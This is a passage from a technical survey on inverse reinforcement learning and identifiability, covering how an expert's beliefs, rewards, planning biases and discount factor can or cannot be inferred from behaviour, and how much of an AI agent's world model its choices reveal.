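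The data nearly always rejected the whole-game model, because it fitted only if servers were implausibly pessimistic. When Nadal served to Federer, the beliefs that fitted this model implied he would win 64% of his service games, but he won 79%. The point model was most often the best fit. Under the beliefs estimated with it, looking further ahead would have gained the servers almost nothing. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the servers chose poorly mainly because they had mistaken beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses, not because they were unable to optimise.

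The known reward is the safest assumption in this study because it comes from the rules of the game, although a player saving energy for later games would violate it. But knowing the reward wasn't enough to identify the beliefs, because the serve directions across the model's 298 states supply only 596 numbers, while a full set of beliefs would contain 1,788. The researchers therefore described the beliefs with 32 parameters.

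The same probabilities also represented both what servers believed and what happened on court. The estimates are therefore a compromise between fitting the serves and fitting the results, which keeps the estimated beliefs closer to the truth than if they were fitted to the serves alone. The data can count against this combination of assumptions, and for two of the ten main pairs a purely descriptive model did better than all three models. The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead we assume the server looks, and a server may make systematic planning errors that none of the three models allows for.

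A known utility also helps when people's learning about their options takes attention. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows, in a benchmark case without private preference shocks, that choices can identify people's prior beliefs, even wrong ones, once the utilities are identified. One of the utilities is much harder to identify if the researcher doesn't already know the beliefs.

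### Learning beliefs on known tasks

If an expert's beliefs stay the same from task to task, the learner can infer them from tasks with known goals and then use them in tasks whose goals are unknown. In 2013 Golub, Chase and Yu applied this idea to a monkey moving a cursor to known targets through a brain–machine interface. The monkey's apparent beliefs about how the cursor would respond explained its control signals better than the true dynamics did.

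*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) extended the approach to larger problems. Its method gives each training task its own $Q$ function, requires all of them to satisfy the soft Bellman equation with a single set of believed dynamics, and looks for the beliefs that make the user's recorded actions most likely. In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL learned the wrong rewards from a user with mistaken beliefs when it used the true dynamics, but could learn accurate ones when it used the inferred beliefs instead.

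They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. A computer assistant could then use those beliefs to work out where a player expected a command to take the craft, and issue the command that would take it there.

Reddy and colleagues warn that many beliefs usually fit a single task equally well. For instance, if the task is to reach a target, the method may infer that the person thinks every action leads there. Their first remedy is to use several tasks. Each known reward adds $n(k-1)$ numbers, so by this count the house would need at least two tasks and the 25-square grid at least 32.

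But even unlimited tasks may not be enough to identify an expert's beliefs. Suppose one soft-optimal expert believes that staying in a room works 90% of the time and switching works 50% of the time, while another believes that both work 75% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.5, the two act identically in every task, whatever rewards the task assigns to each room and action. For example, if each step in room 1 gives a reward of 1 and each step in room 2 gives nothing, both experts choose the action more likely to put them in room 1 about 56% of the time. The first thinks its choice changes the chance of being in room 1 by 40 percentage points, and that room 1 is worth 1.25 more than room 2. The second thinks its choice changes the chance by 50 points, but that room 1 is worth only 1 more. Multiplying the change in probability by the difference in value gives 0.5 for both experts, so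 they choose each action equally often.

Knowing what each expert believes about staying would resolve the ambiguity, much as knowing the reward for one action determined the other rewards. Reddy and colleagues' second remedy also restricts the beliefs, by assuming that the person expects each action to do what some available action really does. This assumption covers someone who has mixed up two buttons but not someone who fears an imaginary pit.

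Identification in this approach depends on the known goals and on the assumption that the expert's beliefs carry over between tasks. We can test this assumption by inferring beliefs from some tasks with known goals and using them to predict behaviour on others. Failed predictions would show that the beliefs changed or that the model was wrong. Even if the predictions were correct, the expert could still hold other beliefs that lead to the same predictions, like those of the two experts above.

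*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) restricts the expert's beliefs to a chosen family of models. In a simulated foraging task, it recovered parameters close to those the agent used. The same approach could detect a superstition, such as an animal's belief that two independent food sources are linked, if the chosen family includes that belief.

### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Sometimes the learner knows neither the expert's reward nor its beliefs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), Herman and colleagues pose the full problem of determining the expert's reward, its beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics. They argue that estimating these together may help because an error in the dynamics can distort the inferred reward. But estimating them together doesn't add any data, so choosing among the many answers that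 fit requires more information or assumptions.

For Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this is a prior assumption about how accurate the expert's beliefs are. Their method chooses the reward and beliefs that maximise the average of

$$\log\pi(a|s)+\kappa\log B(s'|s,a)$$

over the recorded steps, where $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy for that reward and those beliefs. The first term measures how well they explain the expert's actions. The second measures how well the beliefs predict what happened next, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. Wei and colleagues say that without such a restraint, the learner can't tell a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs, and that the prior reduces this problem only "to some extent".

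How much the prior matters depends on the form of the reward. If each state-action pair can have its own reward, some reward fits the actions perfectly under any beliefs. Only the second term distinguishes between beliefs, so even a tiny $\kappa$ makes the estimated beliefs match the recorded frequencies. This amounts to assuming rational expectations, at least for the actions in the record.

With a more restricted reward, the choice of $\kappa$ can determine which beliefs we infer. If the stochastic expert's reward can depend only on the room, a belief that the door of room 2 opens one time in a hundred explains its choices much better than accurate beliefs do, but predicts the recorded moves much worse. A very small $\kappa$ favours the mistaken belief, and a large one favours accurate beliefs. We can't determine the right $\kappa$ from the data, because $\kappa$ represents what we assumed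 about the expert before seeing the data.

The prior does not directly constrain beliefs about actions that never appear in the data. Wei and colleagues show that when $\kappa$ is large, their method in effect uses worst-case predictions for what happens outside the data. For the deterministic expert, it could infer a belief in something like the pit. Such pessimism is useful in robotics because it makes a robot less likely to try moves that nobody has demonstrated. In simulated robot tasks, the method outperformed other IRL methods that learn from a fixed dataset. But those tests measured how well the learned policies performed, so they are not evidence that the expert shared the pessimistic beliefs.

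## What if the expert does not choose the way the model assumes?

If the learner is wrong about how the expert chooses, it can infer the wrong reward even from unlimited data, and sometimes the opposite of the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still misses it. If we know that people underestimate how long work takes, we conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. A learner that models human errors only as random can't rule out that the student overestimated the time needed and wanted to finish even later.

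False beliefs are only one reason a behavioural model can be wrong. People also give in to temptation, look only a few steps ahead and avoid risks that they should take. We can represent all of this as a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy, and ask what the learner can infer when the planner is also unknown.

### Every reward fits every policy

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that the learner already knows the environment and what the expert does in every state. They call a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ compatible with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward, some planner paired with that reward is compatible with the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it is given.

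Here are five compatible pairs for the deterministic expert in the two-room house, who leaves room 2 and then stays in room 1:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises discounted reward | 1 for each step in room 1 |
| Minimises discounted reward | −1 for each step in room 1 |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for staying in room 1 or leaving room 2 |
| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for staying in room 1 or leaving room 2 |
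| Ignores the reward and always heads for room 1 | 0 for everything |

All five predict the expert's behaviour perfectly, but a robot that tried to help would need to know which reward is right. It would take the expert to room 1 under the first reward and to room 2 under the second.

When we knew the planner, watching the expert in more environments narrowed the set of possible rewards. More environments can't separate the first two rows, because a perfect minimiser of $-R$ acts the same as a perfect maximiser of $R$ in every environment. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* puts this in terms of probability: if two theories make the same predictions, no data can change how likely one is relative to the other.

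A robot can't avoid the problem by being cautious either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss possible. Suppose that under $R$ the best plan earns 10, the worst earns 0 and the robot's plan earns $x$. The robot loses $10-x$ if the true reward is $R$ and $x$ if it is $-R$. These losses add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

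### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

The pair that ignores the reward looks contrived, so we might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any compatible pair contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. So $K(\pi)$ can exceed $K(p,R)$ by only a small constant.
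2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. For example, the reward in the third row is 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. These pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so the intended pair and its negative have about the same complexity.
4. The intended pair is probably longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are.

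Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second and third steps for programming languages in which these operations are short, but they only argue for the fourth. One of their examples is an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people's preferences would have to include the size of this bias and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

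The fourth step is the weakest. Suppose a driver always takes the fastest route to the same address in a large city. The shortest program for this policy is probably a route planner plus the address, which is the intended pair. The contrived pairs would need extra code around that program, so simplicity would slightly favour the intended one. How far this extends to people depends on whether the shortest program for their behaviour separates goals from errors the way we would.

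Preferring shorter programs doesn't identify the sign of the reward, because which pair of planner and reward is shorter depends on the programming language. If the language has a built-in command for maximising, the minimiser needs extra bits, and the reverse holds if the built-in command is for minimising. Under a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit, ten bits make a pair about 1,000 times less likely, so choosing the language would settle the sign before we had looked at the expert's behaviour.

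Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. Penalising running time would count against the greedy planner in the third row, which runs the whole policy once for each action it considers, but not against the planner that ignores the reward, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only complicated rewards doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, because it is paired with a reward of zero, and penalising only complicated planners doesn't exclude the greedy planners. We could require the planner and reward to be about equally complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a mixture, greedy in some states and indifferent in others, could meet that requirement.

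### What else could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that it can't learn from behaviour. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. Even a weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the perfect minimiser.

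Evidence about how the expert reaches a decision can also help identify the reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She might want the money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. We would still have to know that the quantity we were reading was her estimated chance of winning.

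If we know how a biased expert plans, their behavior can tell us more about their rewards than a rational expert's would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example where a rational person moves away from a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals which one it is.

The learner can also study the expert on tasks whose rewards it knows, infer how the expert plans, and use that to infer rewards on other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 on randomly generated grids of 196 squares, seven of which had rewards. Their 12 simulated demonstrators included an optimal agent, agents that overestimated or underestimated the chance of the most likely outcome, a short-sighted agent, and agents that gave in to nearby rewards. Half of the 12 also chose actions with some randomness. A neural network learned to imitate the demonstrator's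 planning from 7,000 examples with known rewards. The researchers then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained 1,000 further examples.

A second version, which had no known rewards, started from a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and its estimate of the rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would get by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all the demonstrators.

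| What the learner assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Some rewards are known | 90% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal | 86% |
| Nothing about the planner or rewards | 3% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Yet this version was the best at predicting an optimal demonstrator's moves on grids with new walls, with 72% accuracy against at most 64% for the others. Good predictions of behaviour, even in new environments, are therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

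Learning the planner reduced performance. When the demonstrator was optimal, the version with known rewards earned 87% of the maximum, while a version that replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm earned 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and that agents would need both data and known facts about human biases. Their method also assumed that each demonstrator had the same bias in every task, which they considered a strong assumption for real people.

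### How wrong can the model be?

No behavioural model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write $f$ for the model the learner assumes and $g$ for the rule the expert follows. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers some reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. They consider two kinds of equivalence, in which the rewards either have the same optimal policies or rank all policies in the same order.

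One of their lemmas reduces the problem to a simple test. Provided that $f$ works when it is correct, it is robust to a different rule $g$ exactly when $g$ always does what $f$ would do for some equivalent reward. The results for the three most common models are:

| Assumed model | When the learner still finds the optimal policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, using all the best actions equally often | Never | Never |
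| Boltzmann-rational | The expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only the noise level is wrong |
| Soft-optimal (maximum causal entropy) | The policy is soft-optimal for a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one | Only the noise level is wrong |

The optimal model fails the test because it makes the same prediction for any two rewards with the same optimal policies. This means that no rule $g$ that differs from the model can pass.

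Suppose an expert takes the best action on 98% of steps and chooses at random on the rest. These random choices are unrelated to value, contrary to what the Boltzmann-rational model assumes. A learner using that model misjudges how strong the expert's preferences are but still finds the best actions.

The soft-optimal model is less robust to experts who choose differently. Suppose an expert wants to be in room 2 of the house. It leaves room 1 on 90% of visits, but in room 2 it is careless and stays only 51% of the time. Its more frequent choice is the right one in both rooms. A learner that assumes soft-optimality takes the reward $\log\pi$ to rank policies correctly. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in room 2 forever is worth −1.35 under this reward, while going back and forth between the rooms is worth −1.02. The learner concludes that the expert should keep leaving room 2. It has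 mistaken the expert's carelessness for enjoyment of randomness, and room 2 looks worse when that enjoyment is left out of the reward.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

The 2022 results treat all non-equivalent rewards as equally wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike to 1. They call $f$ $\varepsilon$-robust to $g$ if

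$$f(R_1)=g(R_2)\ \text{ implies }\ d(R_1,R_2)\le\varepsilon.$$

They add three conditions: the error must also be at most $\varepsilon$ when $f$ is correct, $g$ must never produce a policy that $f$ rules out, and $f$ and $g$ must differ.

They then prove that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, none of the three models is $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, unless actions in the environment never affect the next state. The same bound holds for any error in the assumed dynamics, without that exception.

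The house shows how a tiny error can matter. Suppose the stochastic expert, who stays in room 1 with probability 0.8 and in room 2 with probability 0.5, has a discount factor of 0.5, and the learner assumes 0.49. With $\lambda=1$, the rewards that fit are

$$\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-0.49\,v(s') = \big[\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-0.5\,v(s')\big]+0.01\,v(s').$$

The part in brackets ranks policies correctly, so the error is a bonus of $0.01\,v(s')$ for arriving in $s'$. With $v=(2,0)$, this is 0.02 for each arrival in room 1. With $v=(-1000,0)$, it is a penalty of 10, and the best plan under the learned reward is to stay in room 2, although room 1 is better under the true reward. The learned reward fits the behaviour perfectly with either $v$.

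Small changes in the policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. If an expert gets 0.001 more reward for each step in room 1 than in room 2, it heads for room 1 on 50.0125% of steps. An expert with the opposite reward does so on 49.9875%. The two policies are almost identical, but the distance between the rewards is 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this problem.

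These theorems are about the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to fail the definition. In the discount example, the bad reward ranges from about −1,002 to 489, which is implausibly large for a mild preference. If we knew that $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ differed by at most 4, the error would favour one room over the other by at most 0.04 per step. That is small compared with this expert's preferences, but much larger than those of the nearly indifferent expert. To rule out large errors this way, we need to limit the size of the rewards and know that the expert has reasonably strong preferences.

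STARC distances also ignore the scale of the reward, so they count a reversed preference of 0.001 as heavily as one of 1,000, and they don't measure how often large errors occur. Simulations by Shah and colleagues give some idea of that. Assuming Boltzmann-rationality yielded between 71% and 91% of the maximum reward, depending on the demonstrator's bias. Assuming optimality yielded over 80% with every noise-free demonstrator but less than 10% with two of the noisy ones.

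### Can behaviour reveal the discount factor?

The discount factor is a single number, so it might seem like an easy part of the planner to infer. But if we fix the reward of one action in each state, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 fits the same choices with some reward for the other actions. For the stochastic expert, suppose that switching has a reward of 0 in both rooms:

| Assumed discount factor | Reward for staying in room 1 | Reward for staying in room 2 |
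|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Researchers therefore often just pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) studies how to identify it instead by comparing two situations that give the same immediate reward but have different futures. One of its examples is a petrol station's loyalty scheme. A driver's immediate benefit from a tank of petrol shouldn't depend on how many points they have, but a driver who cares about the future has more reason to buy when close to a prize. In the data, purchases did speed up as drivers collected points.

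Suppose action $a$ has the same reward in states $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the reference action $a_0$ has a reward of 0 everywhere. Let $\ell(s)$ be the log-odds of $a$ against $a_0$, and let $D(s)$ be the row $T(\cdot|s,a)-T(\cdot|s,a_0)$. Then

$$\ell(s_1)-\ell(s_2)=\gamma\,\big[D(s_1)-D(s_2)\big](I-\gamma T_0)^{-1}m,$$

where $T_0$ is the transition matrix of the reference action and $m(s)=-\log\pi(a_0|s)$. The learner can estimate everything here except $\gamma$.

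The equation can have more than one solution, because a patient expert facing a small difference in the future may act like an impatient one facing a large difference. In one example with three states, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both satisfy the equation. Abbring and Daljord prove that under mild conditions the solutions are isolated points, and that only finitely many lie below any limit less than 1. The solution is unique if taking the reference action next removes the effect of the current choice, as replacing a bus engine does.

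Such a restriction can also conflict with the data. If staying had the same reward in both rooms of the house, and switching had a reward of 0 in both, the rooms would be identical and the expert would behave the same in each. It doesn't, so no discount factor fits. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction, which concerns a difference in value instead of the immediate reward, gave 0.76 for the same expert, so the estimate depends on the restriction. All of these results also assume that we know the distribution of the private shocks. Abbring and Daljord note that without that knowledge or other restrictions, the data give no information about the discount factor.

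### Using changes over time

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) does not need two situations with equal rewards. Instead, it requires the rewards and the dynamics to stay constant while the expert's choices change, for example because a contract is about to end. Unlike the earlier results on deadlines, it doesn't require the learner to know what happens after the last observed date.

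Their example is a firm that can repair a machine, which is either in good condition or worn. Let $v_t$ be the value at date $t$ of having a worn machine instead of a good one, and let $d$ be the change in the chance of wear caused by a repair. Subtracting the log-odds of repair at date $t+1$ from those at date $t$ removes the immediate reward and leaves

$$z_t=\gamma\,d\,(v_{t+1}-v_{t+2}).$$

With two dates, any discount factor fits if we choose the right change in value. A third date gives $z_2$, and the Bellman equation links the two changes in value:

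$$v_2-v_3=(h_2-h_3)+\gamma\rho\,(v_3-v_4).$$

Here $h_t$ is the difference between a worn and a good machine in $-\log(1-\text{probability of repair})$, and $\rho$ is how much wear today raises the chance of wear tomorrow without a repair. Substituting gives

$$z_1=\gamma\,\big[d\,(h_2-h_3)+\rho z_2\big].$$

In the example, a repair lowers the chance of wear by 0.2, so $d=-0.2$, and $\rho=0.5$. The probability of repairing a good machine is 0.2515, 0.2719 and 0.3363 on the three dates, which gives $z_1=-0.1057$ and $z_2=-0.3051$. With $h_2-h_3=-0.1021$, the bracketed term is −0.1321. Dividing $z_1$ by this term gives a discount factor of 0.80.

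With more states, the learner may need more dates. The equation then links today's change in log-odds to several later changes, with coefficients that contain powers of $\gamma$, which is the backward autoregression of the title. If choices never change, as with the stochastic expert in the house, every discount factor still fits.

Theoretical identification may also be of little use in practice. In the least informative of Liu and Lin's simulations with four states, a typical 95% confidence set from 10,000 runs covered the whole range they searched. Even with a million runs, the set's median length was 0.74.

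### Present bias

A single discount factor can't describe someone who would wait from day 30 to day 31 to get $110 instead of $100, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Economists often model such people with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which values a stream of rewards as

$$u_t+\beta\,(\delta u_{t+1}+\delta^2u_{t+2}+\dots).$$

The factor $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor, and $\beta$ further reduces the value of any reward that isn't immediate. With $\beta=0.7$ and $\delta=0.999$, $110 tomorrow is worth only about $77 today, so the person takes the $100 today. For the choice a month away, $\beta$ reduces both options equally, so the person prefers to wait.

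The learner now also has to know whether people foresee their own impatience. Someone who does may avoid a route that passes a temptation, while someone who doesn't will take it and give in. Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that choices over time can identify $\beta$, $\delta$ and the rewards for people who fully foresee their impatience and face a final date. The proof requires rewards that don't change over time and some pairs of actions known to have equal rewards. It doesn't extend to people who only partly foresee their impatience, because their behaviour depends on what they expect to do later, which the data don't include.

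Adding present bias to the model doesn't always improve the estimates. Liu and Lin simulated people with $\beta=0.7$ and $\delta=0.8$, then estimated $\delta$ with and without allowing for present bias. With a million runs, the model with present bias had a smaller average bias (0.034 compared with 0.049), but its estimates varied more from sample to sample, so its typical error was larger (0.109 compared with 0.083).

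## How much of an AI agent's goals and world model can be read from its behaviour?

Watching an AI agent in one environment often doesn't show what it would do if the environment changed, even when we know its goal and it has accurate beliefs about that environment. We can learn much more by giving the agent many goals and seeing how its choices vary. AI systems suit this test because we can run them thousands of times. We can also compare a model with its version from before training, which helps when the goal is unknown.

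### Predicting an agent after a change

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent maximises expected utility according to its own world model. This model is a structural causal model, which can also be used to answer counterfactual questions about individual cases. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision in the environment where we observe the agent. They also assume that we can see the utility the agent obtains, so we don't have to infer its goal.

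The data must cover every decision, which excludes agents with fully deterministic policies. An agent is weakly predictable after a known change to the environment if we can rule out at least one decision, whichever of the possible world models it has. It is strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and tries to maximise recoveries. Blood pressure is at level 1 in 40% of patients and level 0 in the rest. Hidden factors, such as a patient's fitness, affect both blood pressure and recovery. The data show the following shares of all patients:

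| Blood pressure and outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, recovers | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Level 1, doesn't recover | 0.2 | 0 |
| Level 0, recovers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Level 0, doesn't recover | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Treatment 1 is better overall, with a recovery rate of 60% compared with 40%. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. Treatment 1 still looks better, because everyone who was naturally at level 1 recovered with it. But those patients may differ from the other 60%, and the data don't show how the others would respond at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the table exactly:

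| Recovery rate with everyone at level 1 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First world model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second world model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. We can't determine which model the AI has by collecting more data from the original environment.

We can still limit how far the models disagree. With treatment 1, at least 40% of patients must recover after the change, because we know the outcome for those who were already at level 1. With treatment 0, at most 80% can recover, because we know that 20% don't. So the AI could believe that treatment 1 is worse by up to 0.4. It could also believe that treatment 0 is worse by up to 0.8, because treatment 0 might cure only 20% of patients and treatment 1 might cure all of them. Bellot and colleagues write these limits as −0.4 for treatment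 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0. We could rule out a treatment only if the limit for the other one were positive.

Their Theorem 1 generalises this calculation. Suppose the change sets some variables to $z$, and the agent sees information $c$ before deciding. Three numbers then describe each decision $d$ in the data: $m_d$ is the share of cases that have both $c$ and $z$, $u_d$ is the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $k_d$ is the share of cases that don't have $z$. We can rule out decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

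$$\frac{u_d\,m_d}{m_d+k_d} \;>\; \frac{u_{d^*}m_{d^*}+k_{d^*}}{m_{d^*}+k_{d^*}}.$$

The left side is the worst case for $d$, in which every case that didn't naturally have $z$ ends up with information $c$ and utility 0. The right side is the best case for $d^*$, in which all such cases have utility 1. In the medical example, the AI sees no information before deciding, so both denominators equal 1.

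The agent is easier to predict if $z$ was already common. For example, if more than two-thirds of patients had naturally been at level 1, with the same recovery rates among them, we could have ruled out treatment 0. Watching the agent in several environments also tightens the limits. But if we know only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, we can't rule out any decision, whatever data we have.

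### Weaker assumptions, and beliefs about harm

Real agents may have slightly wrong beliefs, or pursue something that only correlates with the utility we record. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the limits for the medical AI under such conditions:

| Assumption about the AI | Limit for treatment 1 | Limit for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs and known goal | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
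| Counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Has a goal with no known relation to recovery | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the observations give no information about what the AI will choose. We can also allow for an agent that ignores small differences in utility by requiring the left side of the inequality to exceed the right by more than a set threshold. Knowing part of the causal structure narrows the limits again.

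The same framework applies to an agent's beliefs about harm. Under the definition Bellot and colleagues use, treatment 1 harms a patient who doesn't recover but would have recovered with treatment 0. This is an individual counterfactual, so the data only show that the AI could believe treatment 1 harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients. The upper limit is everyone who would recover with treatment 0.

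Behaviour constrains the agent's beliefs about fairness even less. Bellot and colleagues consider how much the agent believes a person's outcome would change if that person had belonged to another group. If the average utility in the person's own group is 0.7, the believed change could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and includes 0, so we can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent believes its decisions are unfair, or close to fair, by this definition.

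### Agents that adapt to many changes

So far we have watched the agent only before the change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers what we could learn from an agent's choices under many different changes. It proves that if we know the agent's utility function and the agent chooses optimally after all of these changes, its choices determine the causal relations and probabilities that matter for its utility, except in some finely tuned environments.

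The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent forecasts either "rain" or "dry" and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. We don't know the natural chance of rain, $p$, but we can force rain with probability $q$ and tell the agent what $q$ is. The total chance of rain is then $q+(1-q)p$, and the agent should forecast rain once this exceeds one half. If it switches at $q=0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.2. To find out how a cold front affects rain, we could repeat this while forcing a front to arrive, and again while preventing one.

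This also works for an imperfect agent. If the agent always comes within a small amount $\delta$ of the best possible utility, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to $\delta$, though we may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after these changes. Their results cover single decisions that don't influence the environment, so they don't apply to the two-room house, where each action affects the next state.

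### Recovering transition probabilities from choices between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to sequences of actions. The agent receives a goal and acts in an environment where every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a list of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest list. On every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

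Suppose the door out of room 2 works with an unknown probability, and the agent starts in room 1. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- choose "stay" first, then make ten attempts to leave room 2, of which at most $r$ succeed
- choose "switch" first, then make ten attempts to leave room 2, of which more than $r$ succeed.

The agent can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it should pick the more likely option, and its first action shows which one it picked. If the door works 70% of the time, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so an optimal agent chooses "switch" when $r$ is 6 and "stay" when $r$ is 7. From these two choices, we can infer that the door works between about 65% and 74% of the time.

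Longer goals give more precise estimates. Richens and colleagues prove that we can recover every transition probability $T$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2T(1-T)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a door that works 70% of the time, the error is at most 7 percentage points for an agent with $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$. The bound is the same for an agent with $\delta=0.9$, which might succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, if it can handle goals of depth 901. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident, the bound at depth 101 is 0.45 percentage points even for an optimal agent. This is larger than the chance itself, so the agent might not know that accidents are possible.

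Goals that count successes can also distinguish beliefs that ordinary rewards can't. We saw earlier that in every task with a fixed reward for each room and action, an expert who believes staying works 90% of the time and switching 50% acts the same as one who believes both work 75% of the time. But if we asked both about ten attempts at switching, the first would change its choice at $r=5$ and the second at $r=8$.

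The theorem recovers the true dynamics because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds at its goals. Richens and colleagues point out that if we assume only that the agent acts competently given its beliefs, the same procedure recovers the dynamics it believes in. They also stress that their result shows that the agent's policy contains information about the dynamics, not that the agent uses it to plan.

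In experiments, a simplified procedure was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as in the bound. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

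### Short-sighted and random agents

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can act optimally without revealing any transition probability. Suppose in room 1 staying works with probability $p$ and switching with probability $q$. An agent that wants to be in room 2 on the next step should switch if $q$ is greater than $1-p$. If it switches, we learn that $p+q$ is at least 1, but either could still be anything between 0 and 1. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general for goals that must be met immediately after the first action. We can therefore learn little from their experiment and theorem about a system that only makes one-step predictions or classifications.

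*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. An agent with a higher $\delta$ could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The error still falls as $1/\sqrt n$, but the guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents.

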